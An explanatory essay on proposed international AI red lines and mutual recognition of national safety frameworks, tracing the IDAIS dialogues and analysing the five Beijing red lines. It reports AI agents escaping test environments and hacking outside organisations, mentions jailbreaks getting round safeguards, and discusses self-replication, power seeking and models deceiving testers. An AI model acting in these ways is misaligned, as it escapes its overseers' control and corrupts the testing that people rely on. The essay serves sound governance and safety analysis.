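# International statements on AI red lines and the mutual recognition of national safety frameworks

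## What red lines and mutual recognition are meant to do

In AI governance, a red line is a limit on an AI system's behavior, capabilities or uses that holds regardless of the benefit of crossing it. Since 2023, scientists and governance experts from China, the West and other countries have signed joint statements proposing such limits for all countries. In Venice in September 2024, they also proposed that each country keep its own AI safety rules and that countries accept one another's results. No binding worldwide agreement on AI yet contains either proposal. On 1 December 2026, European Union ministers were still calling for the launch of such an agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays a report by Politico.

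### The systems and the dangers

The proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because the same model can draft contracts, write software and answer questions about viruses, its developer cannot list in advance everything that people will do with it. A frontier model from 2023 is ordinary by 2026, so any rule that names a fixed level of skill has to be revised repeatedly.

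Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. It was the near-term worry at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese, Western and other scientists that began in October 2023. In its first statement, IDAIS (2023) warned that malicious users could easily get round the safety filters of the day, and that frontier systems might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. At the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, the signatories said that AI was enabling less skilled people to cause harm and increasing the amount of harm that anyone could cause (text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). They expected groups and individuals with minimal capacity to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states by April 2027.

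Loss of control occurs when a system does something its developers did not want and they cannot reliably stop or correct it, even if nobody intends harm. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI said its AI agents (programs that use a model to take actions on computers by themselves) had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that some of their models had hacked outside organisations during tests. These systems went beyond the limits their testers had set. The failures were much smaller than the permanent escape the 2023 signatories had in mind, but they were of the same type and happened at companies that were looking for them.

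### Three kinds of red line

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025, defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". Most regulation, by contrast, weighs benefits against harms. A medicines agency, for example, approves a drug with known side effects if the benefit outweighs them. Because red lines don't allow this weighing, the list has to be short and limited to things that almost everyone already rejects. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council say that a red line should be clearly defined, prohibit something obviously unacceptable and apply universally. They concede that several of their own candidates don't meet these criteria. Defamation, for instance, has different legal definitions in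 different countries.

Russell and his colleagues sort red lines into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours, as does the essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*. The second category also contains a third kind of red line, on capabilities. The Global Call's organisers define behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", but a system may never do something it is able to do. The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 and drew up the first list of five red lines separated behaviours from capabilities, at least in their wording. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they wrote that no AI system "should take actions" to increase its power unduly, and that none "should be able to" copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

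A break-in at a hospital's computer network is an example of how much depends on where the line is drawn among the three places.

A limit on use forbids people to carry out such an attack with AI. The model may still be capable of it, and the law punishes the attacker, usually after the event. Diplomats know this kind of limit best, but agreement has still been difficult. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they agreed only to continue for two more years, without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The same month, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions that involve AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government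 has explained how this will work.

A limit on behaviour applies to the AI system itself. For example, the system must not break into a hospital, even when its user orders it to or when the break-in would serve a harmless task the user has given it. The duty falls on the developer, mostly before release, because the developer has to build the refusal in. The refusal also has to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts devised to get round a model's safeguards.

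A limit on capability goes further still by prohibiting any system that has the skill to carry out the attack by itself. A model that could do it but always refuses would comply with the limit on behaviour but violate the limit on capability. The reason for this stricter limit is clearest with open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and alter. No one can recall such a model, and the London signatories call the safeguards inside today's models, especially open-weight ones, fragile and "routinely bypassed". If refusals are that easy to remove, the danger depends on what the model is able to do.

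Many of these skills also have good uses. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help someone repair them as well as attack them. The London signatories accept this, since they want developers to give verified defenders early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, which presupposes that such models exist. Companies have made a similar compromise in their own safety policies. The Global Call's organisers cite OpenAI's rule that, above a critical level of skill in cyberattack, it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. They count this as a red line coming into practice, but under the definition used here it is only a conditional threshold, because development may resume once OpenAI has specified the safeguards. Much of what governments and companies call red lines is conditional in this way.

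### Why one country is not enough

All of these limits could be written into national law, and some already are. The case for international limits starts from the fact that AI crosses borders. A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in a hundred others the same day, and an attacker who uses it may be in a third country and the victim in a fourth. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a diplomatic statement of 10 November, states that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact". Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave the same reason when he joined a call for international oversight in September 2026. Even the strictest Singaporean law would leave the country's hospitals exposed to models built elsewhere.

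The other argument concerns competition. Suppose two rival states both have leading developers, and one forbids its developers to build a system that can run cyberattacks by itself. Its companies lose time and perhaps customers, but the rival's companies build the system anyway, so the first state does not get the safety it wanted. Because both governments can foresee this, each hesitates to act first. The scientists at the first IDAIS meeting had this in mind when they asked governments to "rein in reckless competition".

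How to break the deadlock depends on what the rivals want. If each most wants joint restraint and merely fears being the only one to stop, reliable information about the other side may be enough. If each most wants to press on while the other holds back, an agreement also needs penalties. The Global Call's organisers lean towards the first view, arguing that even hostile governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders. Donald Trump's public statements fit the second better. The Slovak news site Refresher's *Svetoví lídri varujú pred nekontrolovaným vývojom AI. Žiadajú záväzné bezpečnostné pravidlá* reports that he rejects stricter rules on the ground that the United States has to keep its lead over China, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) describes his position in much the same terms.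 Because this is an argument against restraint by one side alone, it leaves open what he would accept if China took on the same limits.

Advocates also say that firm limits would build public trust and make people more willing to adopt AI. This is probably true, but it is a weaker reason for international agreement, because a government can earn its own citizens' trust with a national law.

### Common lines, separate rulebooks

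The IDAIS signatories' first steps leave the examination of frontier models to national authorities rather than a single world regulator, though they envisage a more global arrangement in the long run. Countries would share the red lines, and in Beijing the signatories asked domestic regulators to adopt "globally aligned requirements" against crossing them. Each country would run its own safety framework, meaning the rules and procedures by which it obtains assurance about frontier AI. Assurance covers the tests, audits, monitoring and other evidence that give outsiders grounds to believe a developer's claim that a system is safe.

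The Venice text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), outlines how such a framework would work. A developer must demonstrate to its domestic authorities that a system will not cross a red line. The authorities set an early-warning threshold below each line, at a measured level of capability where stricter checks begin. A model under the threshold needs only limited testing. If a model is above it, the developer submits a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a given use, and independent auditors examine it. Monitoring continues after release. The signatories expected countries to differ in the details, but said only briefly how to handle this, writing that "states should collaborate to achieve mutual recognition and commensurability of frameworks".

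Driving licences illustrate both mutual recognition and commensurability. A woman who passed her test in Portugal may drive in Finland without taking a Finnish test, even though the two countries teach and examine drivers differently. Finland's acceptance of Portugal's result is mutual recognition. This is sensible because both licences use the same lettered categories, so a Finnish police officer can see whether hers covers a car, a motorcycle or a lorry. Commensurability means that the results of the two systems can be compared on a common scale in this way. Either can exist without the other. Two countries may be able to compare their results exactly and still insist on testing everything twice. It is worse if one country accepts the other's certificates out of friendship, with no clear idea of what level of danger they rule out.

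Under mutual recognition, a developer in country A would satisfy A's authorities, and country B would admit the model based on their finding. The Venice signatories want auditors to have access to a developer's staff, systems and records. A company may grant this access to its own government, but it is unlikely to grant it to twenty foreign governments, least of all that of a rival power. Recognition would let B benefit from an inspection it could never carry out itself. The weakness is that B would depend on A's competence and honesty, when A has a reason to favour its own companies. For this reason, the Venice signatories also called for research into verification, meaning ways to check what a developer or state does without relying on trust.

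Shared red lines also matter for mutual recognition. If countries A and B drew their lines in different places, B would accept A's judgment of what is intolerable every time it accepted one of A's results.

The safety of frontier models is harder to judge than that of foreign drivers, which limits the comparison with driving licences. Finland has decades of accident figures to show whether foreign drivers are safe, but nobody has a comparable record for frontier models. The Venice signatories themselves wrote that testing yields only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model.

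Mutual recognition has drawn far less attention than red lines, but it has some backers. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed minimum global baselines for documentation and disclosure, and templates for mutual recognition. According to a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica has suggested that states first agree on shared terms and comparable classes of risk, and meanwhile build "pathways towards mutual recognition of testing, auditing, and certification". Comparable classes of risk amount to commensurability, and they are a sensible place to start. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked in November 2026 for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks.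 A day earlier, at a summit in Barbados, he had given states a year to develop a multilateral framework, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

### The main texts

Expert texts of the IDAIS type are consensus statements that named participants sign and that bind no government. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* mentions its meeting in Shanghai. Experts have also written such statements outside IDAIS, including the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Governments have issued most of their statements at a series of AI summits that began in Britain in November 2023. Renaissance Numérique (2024), a French think tank, gives the number of signatories for the first two summits, and *The Future of the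 AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) follows the series as far as New Delhi. Outside the summits, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which is not binding (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

| Date | Text | Who signed | Legal force |
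|---|---|---|---|
| 31 Oct 2023 | IDAIS-Oxford statement | Experts | None |
| 1–2 Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments (28, per Renaissance Numérique) | Not binding |
| 11 Mar 2024 | IDAIS-Beijing statement | Experts | None |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Companies (16 at first, later 20) | Voluntary |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Governments (27 and the EU) | Not binding |
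| 5 Sept 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (opened for signature) | Governments | Treaty; binds the states that join |
| 8 Sept 2024 | IDAIS-Venice statement | Experts | None |
| July 2025 | IDAIS-Shanghai statement | Experts | None |
| 22 Sept 2025 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Experts, public figures and organisations | None |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Governments | Not binding |
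| April 2026 | IDAIS-London statement (text from Tsinghua AIR) | Experts | None |
| July 2026 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 edition | Experts | None |
| 21 Sept 2026 | A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Governments (leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission) | Not binding |
| Late Sept 2026 | White House accord on internal oversight (per Sputnik) | Companies (six), with the US government | Voluntary |
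| 10 Nov 2026 | Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | Governments | Not binding |
| 23 Nov 2026 | Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity (per Xinhua) | Issued by the summit in Barbados | Not binding |

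## How experts from rival countries agree on a text

Five of the expert statements listed above came out of IDAIS, whose meetings are a form of Track 2 dialogue, meaning talks on a matter of state between people who do not speak for their governments. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) discusses two reasons for governments to be nervous about such talks. Participants may pass on know-how for building more dangerous systems, or they may let slip how far their own country has got. The paper lists consensus on red lines among the subjects that carry little of either risk. For example, two scientists can agree that no AI system should help anyone build a nerve agent without describing what their own laboratories' newest models can do.

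### Who calls the meeting and who pays

Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Stuart Russell teaches at Berkeley. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Because two convenors are in China and two are in North America, neither side has to attend as the other's guest.

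The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, does the practical work. It started in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and had become independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on its board. The Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the organisers' own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. One known funder is the Packard Foundation, whose *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

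The source of a meeting's funding matters more than the amount. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a handbook for organisers published on the same day as the first IDAIS statement, describes the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain discussed nuclear arms control from 1957. According to the handbook, Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics thought biased towards communism.

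The handbook also advises organisers to invite people who "will engage constructively", most of them with a technical background and none of them official representatives of a government. It recommends adding participants from third countries, so that the meeting looks less like a contest between two powers, and people whose opinions of the other country differ, so that the participants are not mostly doves. Guest and colleagues admit that they had little experience of AI safety dialogues when they wrote the handbook, and IDAIS may not have followed all of its advice.

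### Five meetings

| Meeting | Partner hosts | Theme | Some signatories from outside universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | Extreme risks in general | An OECD official; a former head of the UK government's AI office |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines | The heads of Zhipu AI and RealAI; ByteDance's head of research; Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat |
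| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Enforcing the red lines | An Anthropic researcher; Zhipu's chief scientist; the chair of Europe's AI standards committee; a Singaporean official; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems and loss of control | A co-founder of StepFun; an Anthropic researcher; two staff of CAICT, a Chinese state research institute |
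| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyber and biological attacks that use AI | Governance experts |

In June 2026, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) counted these five meetings. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) places the first earlier in October 2023 than the 31 October date on the organisers' page, which was the day of the press release. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives 18–20 October.

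Some convenors have ties to the host institutions. Russell founded the Berkeley centre that helped to run the first meeting, and Yao is dean of the Qi Zhi Institute. The number of signatories grew from 19 at Ditchley to 32 in Shanghai, according to lists from CHAI and IDAIS. Many signed more than once. Eleven of the 19 at Ditchley signed again in Beijing, and 19 of the 32 in Shanghai had already signed in Venice. But only seven people signed all four statements up to 2025: the four convenors, the law professor Gillian Hadfield, and the organisers Gleave and Heide.

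Employees of several AI developers have signed, most of them from Chinese companies. Anthropic is the only leading Western developer with an employee among the signatories up to 2025, although Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai, was also an adviser to xAI. No signatory lists an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, or with the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. These companies would have to change what they build if states adopted the red lines.

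The lists also don't fit the definition of Track 2 neatly. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, was an assistant chief executive of the Singaporean agency that regulates digital media. Guest and Williams call unofficial talks that include some government officials "track 1.5", which arguably describes the Venice meeting. Participants with no government post also differ in how close they are to government. Guest and colleagues expect people from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections on average than Americans do. Those connections may limit what they can say, but may also help them pass on what they hear to officials.

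### From discussion to signature

On the first day of the two-day Beijing meeting, participants presented research agendas and possible forms of regulation, and by the end of that day they had a consensus statement, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In Venice, the text drew on sessions about early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) and verification. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) says that participants spent the first half of the event developing the text. In London, participants drafted and signed their statement over three days.

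That is very fast for a document with about thirty signatories in two languages. Somebody probably arrives with a draft, but the organisers do not explain in their accounts who writes it or what happens to a sentence that one participant rejects. Participants have some contact beforehand. A month before London, Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua and discussed AI safety with Yao and others, according to Tsinghua IIIS.

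The handbook at least shows what Heide and his colleagues thought would work. They recommend technical sessions because technical questions more often have a right answer, and people who have solved one together may find the political questions easier afterwards. A facilitator should restate a participant's view before replying, to check their understanding, and should split the meeting into working groups when the main group is stuck. Participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, so a scientist from Beijing or Berkeley can concede a point without having to defend the concession at home. However, outsiders see only the final wording and cannot tell which proposals the group gave up to reach it.

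A signature is personal. When Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement, Zhipu took on no obligation.

The scientists then take the text to senior officials and company heads. The first statement appeared on the eve of the Bletchley summit, and *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) lists informing talks between governments as one purpose of the meeting. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI. In Venice, they presented their text to policymakers and other experts, including Mary Robinson, who also signed it. After the Shanghai meeting, they again met senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

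The organisers' accounts mention no American officials at any of these presentations, and none of the five meetings took place in the United States. This is a large gap in a process that is supposed to bring together the two leading AI powers.

### One statement in two languages

IDAIS publishes its statements in English and Chinese, and the two versions do not always match. The London statement ends with a warning that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, but the Chinese version on Tsinghua AIR's site says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

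This is probably a translation mistake. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousand and a hundred million, while English uses thousands and millions, so translators can easily be off by one digit. A deliberate change would more likely have moved both figures in the same direction.

The English and Chinese footnotes define "non-state actors" differently, and this difference could matter more. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that have the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese one covers actors without government authorisation, whose motives include ideology and profit. A private hacking firm that secretly works for a state is a non-governmental entity, so the English definition seems to include it, but it has a government's authorisation, so the Chinese definition excludes it. Governments accuse each other of using such firms,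 and a treaty with this discrepancy would let each side choose the reading that favours it.

Another pair of English and Chinese phrases is relevant to mutual recognition. In English, the signatories want leading countries to develop "domestic capacity" to evaluate frontier systems. The Chinese word for "domestic" is *zizhu*, meaning autonomous or independent, which Chinese policy also uses for technological self-reliance. Both phrases allow a country to accept another's results, but the Chinese one leans more towards each country doing its own testing.

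The first statement had similar problems. Its English text says that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese says that it will. The English says developers should demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction", and the Chinese adds that the purpose is to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds more like a licence. The English also calls AI safety a "global public good", an economist's term for something that benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. The 2023 Chinese version says only "common interest", but by the Venice statement the translators were using the standard Chinese term for a public good.

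Tsinghua AIR labels the English version of the London text as the original and the Chinese as the official translation, so the English presumably prevails where the two differ. Treaties usually state which language versions carry authority, and states often insist on equal status for their own languages. The easiest remedy is for experts from both sides to compile a glossary of key terms together, as Guest and colleagues proposed in 2023. They thought that compiling it could itself be a start to cooperation.

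### Other ways to reach a common text

IDAIS organisers choose their own participants, and a signature means that the signatory endorses a recommendation. Three other efforts do both things differently.

The Singapore Consensus, which came out of a conference in April 2025, sets priorities for safety research. A list of research problems is much easier to agree on than a list of prohibitions, because nobody has to stop doing anything. Singapore's government hosts the effort, and SCAI's *Fynn Heide* (2025), a page on the conference's official site, lists the IDAIS organiser as a "contributor". This is a weaker label than "signatory", since a contributor took part in the work but may not accept every line.

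Governments have more say over who works on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence survey that Bengio chairs. More than 30 countries and international bodies, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel. Its outside reviewers included RAND, the Mozilla Foundation and the African Centre for Technology Studies. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) praised the 2024 interim edition for being open about uncertainty and for not pushing a single definition of AI safety. Experts can sign such a survey while disagreeing about what governments should do, and nominating an adviser does not mean a country accepts the findings.

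The United Nations has gone furthest in giving states control over the choice of authors. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. The General Assembly appoints them on the Secretary-General's recommendation, and they serve in a personal capacity. The panel's mandate is to produce assessments that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. It published a preliminary report in July 2026.

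The UN panel can claim to have been appointed by the world's governments, but it is not allowed to tell them what to prohibit. IDAIS can propose a prohibition within two days because its signatories answer to nobody, but governments can ignore it for the same reason. An international red line needs both a prohibition and a mandate from governments, so a body with that mandate eventually has to adopt what a group like IDAIS has written.

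Some of the same people worked on several of these texts, so agreement between the texts does not count as separate confirmation. Bengio convened IDAIS and chairs the International AI Safety Report, Heide organised IDAIS and contributed to the Singapore text, and many of the other experts belong to the same professional networks.

### Whether governments listen

Supporters of such dialogues usually point to the Pugwash conferences. New America's *To Achieve Global AI Cooperation We Need Multidisciplinary Dialogues* recounts that the first meeting brought together 22 scientists from 10 nations. The conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Historians are more reserved about how Pugwash worked. Kraft and Sachse, cited by Guest and colleagues, find that the participants never managed to put national loyalties aside, although Pugwash was founded on the idea that scientists could. But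 believing in that idea helped keep some goodwill alive when relations between the blocs were at their worst. The historians therefore credit Pugwash with keeping a channel open, but not with causing a treaty.

Politics also kept some groups away from the Pugwash conferences. President Johnson's administration avoided contact because it feared being accused of dealing with communist stooges, while other groups found the conferences too anti-communist.

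Pugwash is also an imperfect precedent for AI. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so scientists who persuaded a government had persuaded the weapons' owner. Companies build frontier AI, and most IDAIS signatories don't run these companies. By contrast, biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to suggest safety guidelines for research that many of them did themselves, on recombinant DNA. They could apply the guidelines in their own laboratories without waiting for a law.

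In the press release after Venice, Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the IDAIS convenors, made the boldest claim for its influence. He said that many governments, "including China", had used its statements as a reference when they drew up policies and regulations. He is well placed to know, but he has an interest in the answer, and he named no policy or borrowed wording. The organisers' report that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" in Beijing is also weak evidence, since officials can do that without committing to anything. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, is further removed from the meetings. It credits Track 2 statements with informing official negotiations, and its references include the Ditchley and Beijing texts. This is evidence that an international body reads the statements, but not that a negotiator changed position because of one.

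The evidence that taking part changes institutions at home is better. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes elsewhere. It finds that a small group of Chinese scientists had worried about AI safety since the late 2010s. It also finds that senior Chinese figures helped lead to the new body by appearing in international forums and publications, such as the Bletchley summit. Carnegie is not a complete outsider, because its president signed the Venice statement, but its account is more specific than Zhang's. It describes a slower kind of influence, in which scientists gain standing abroad and use it at home. By July 2025 the association was hosting the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, while IDAIS participants signed their own statement on the sidelines,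 according to the newsletter recap *Special Edition*.

Even if governments adopted wording from these statements, its origin would be hard to trace, because some signatories also hold official roles. Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI safety institute, both signed in Beijing and Venice. Zeng Yi, another signatory, sat on the UN's advisory body on AI. Sebastian Hallensleben signed in Venice while he chaired the committee that writes Europe's AI standards. If a phrase from Venice appeared in a European standard, he might have taken it from Venice to the committee or brought it to Venice himself.

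Participants in other dialogues make a more modest case. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes its long-running talks with Tsinghua on AI and national security as a place to test ideas before governments settle their positions, and says that mutual interest has sustained the talks without mutual trust. This is plausible but almost impossible to check, since nobody can observe what policy would have emerged without the talks. The number of dialogues is also weak evidence of their effect. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites the consultancy Concordia AI's count of 12 such dialogues between China and the West, but notes that expectations still diverge widely.

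### Who is missing from the room

Critics can fairly say that the signatories of IDAIS statements agree because those who disagree did not attend. Everyone who signs has accepted an invitation to a meeting about extreme risks from AI. People who think those risks imaginary have little reason to go, and the organisers have little reason to invite them. Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival, signed none of the four statements up to 2025, while Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, signed three.

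The organisers come closest to a reply in the handbook, where they largely concede the point. Guest and colleagues want participants who are keen to work with others on safety. They ask for a diversity of views about the other country but don't mention diversity of views about the danger. They hope a published text will create common knowledge. If American experts believe that nobody in China worries about AI, and Chinese experts believe the same of America, both may hold back from safety measures that they expect the other side not to match. A joint statement corrects that mistake even when the signatories are unrepresentative.

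I find no fault with that reply as far as it goes.

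## What the proposed red lines say

The five red lines from the March 2024 Beijing meeting would fit on half a page. Six months later in Venice, the IDAIS signatories still cited them, writing of red lines "such as those defined in" the Beijing statement.

Each of the five red lines has an AI system as its grammatical subject. A court cannot fine an AI system, so someone else has to carry the duty. IDAIS places it on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross a line. In a paper with Guan and other colleagues, Zeng Yi, who signed in Beijing, says red lines should constrain advanced AI and also "their related AI actors", presumably the people and organisations behind it.

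### Copying and self-improvement

The first red line is that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...". It covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater abilities. Because the line limits what a system is able to do, a system that has never copied itself still crosses it if it could do so without a person's consent. A system is exempt only if it needs both human approval and human assistance.

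Suppose a company has a model that trains its own successor. The model writes the training code, picks the data and proposes each training run. An engineer reads a summary and clicks "approve". After forty runs the successor is better than the original.

The red line applies because the successor is a new system of greater ability. The engineer gave explicit approval forty times, but it is doubtful that she gave any assistance, because the model did all the work. Counting her clicks as assistance would mean that requiring assistance adds nothing to requiring approval. If they don't count, the company has crossed the line even though she agreed to every step.

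The words "be able to" raise a separate problem, because they make compliance depend on the company's access controls as well as on the model. If the model holds the passwords to the company's computers and could start a run without the engineer, it is able to improve itself without approval, and the company has crossed the line before any unapproved run takes place. If the computers need a key that the model cannot get, the company probably complies. The same model could therefore comply in one data centre and break the rule in another, and once somebody steals or publishes it, the original controls no longer restrict it.

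The engineer also does not have to understand what she approves. She could approve two hundred runs a day based only on one-line summaries, and her approval would still be explicit.

Other versions of this red line would settle the case differently. One of the examples in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is a ban on systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". That version doesn't mention assistance, so the click counts as sufficient authorization as long as the model can't bypass the click. In the World Economic Forum article, Russell and his colleagues say only that AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves. A better successor isn't a copy, so the case falls outside their line.

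*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the essay on the OECD's AI site, describes self-replication as a red line that should be fairly easy to define because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. This is true of copying, but the essay's definition also includes improvement, which is a matter of degree.

### Power seeking

No AI system "should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". This line prohibits such actions but not the ability to take them. The signatories had little choice, because most useful AI agents can rent servers, spend money and write persuasive emails, and a system that can do these things is able to gain power.

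This red line applies whether or not a human has approved the action. Its only exemption comes from the word "unduly", which implies that some gains in power are acceptable without specifying which. The OECD.AI essay gives two unclear cases, a persuasive answer to a question and an agent that obtains more computing power for a harmless goal set by its user. It suggests that the red line should instead cover an action that leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future".

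The proposed definition is easier to test because a tester could at least try to measure whether an agent has gained a substantially greater capability. But it leaves out the judgement that "unduly" expressed, so it also covers gains that nobody would call undue, such as when a user asks an agent to rent ten extra servers for the weekend. The essay's other suggestion, a list of special cases, is slower but more promising. People would still have to judge what is undue, but they would do so in advance and in writing.

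### Weapons of mass destruction

Under the red line on weapons of mass destruction, AI systems may not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design" such weapons, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. To apply this line, someone has to compare what people can do with and without the model. Specialists call the difference uplift.

"Substantially" is hard to interpret because the Beijing text gives no figure and doesn't specify whether the ratio or the difference matters. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 untrained people could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with the help of the internet, and 6 in 1,000 with the help of a model. The model would triple the number who succeed, but 994 in 1,000 would still fail. Russell and his colleagues also concede that this line is difficult to define clearly, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's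 intent and background knowledge. For example, a paragraph containing nothing new to a virologist might give a student the missing step.

The verb "design" narrows the line, because someone who grows a known pathogen from a published recipe is not designing anything. The reference to the two conventions may cover this case, since they also forbid producing and stockpiling such weapons, but the line has no equivalent clause for nuclear weapons.

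The word "actors" is very broad, and the line has no exemptions. Read literally, it would prohibit a nuclear-armed state's weapons laboratory from using AI to design a warhead. It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting this, and the signatories may not have intended it. The World Economic Forum version refers to "malicious actors" and the London statement to non-state actors. These versions are much easier for governments to accept because they mostly don't apply to governments.

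### Cyberattacks

The fourth line rules out any system with the ability to "autonomously execute" attacks that cause "serious financial losses" or comparable damage. Like the line on copying, it limits ability, but the word "autonomously" narrows it considerably. A model that guides a criminal through every stage of a break-in stays within the line if it waits for his instructions each time. The line has no exemption for security firms that attack their clients' networks by agreement to find weak points, so their tools would cross it if they worked well enough on their own.

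"Serious" is vague, but a government could define it by setting a monetary threshold for losses. The harder problem is that the harm an attack causes depends on the victim. The same attack may fail against an up-to-date network and paralyse an old one. If every hospital replaced its software, fewer AI systems would be able to cause serious losses, even though the AI systems themselves had not changed.

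The Global Call's version would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. It describes the attacks more specifically, including mass phishing that a novice could run, attacks on well-defended infrastructure that a system carries out alone from break-in to damage, and the discovery and use of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. A company could build systems capable of all these attacks without crossing the line, as long as it kept them under control.

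### Deception

The last line forbids any system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross one of the other lines. It doesn't cover a chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund. The line protects the testing that the other four depend on, because a system that can deceive its testers may pass even if it is likely or able to cross those lines.

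"Consistently" is an odd qualifier here. A model that misleads its testers one time in twenty hardly does so consistently, but that one time could be enough if the regulator examines it only once. The red line also doesn't require intent. A model may look harmless because the testers asked the wrong questions, and it is unclear whether the model would then have "caused" the misunderstanding. Because the line has no exemption for research, a scientist who trains a small model to deceive, in order to learn how to detect deception in larger ones, would be in breach.

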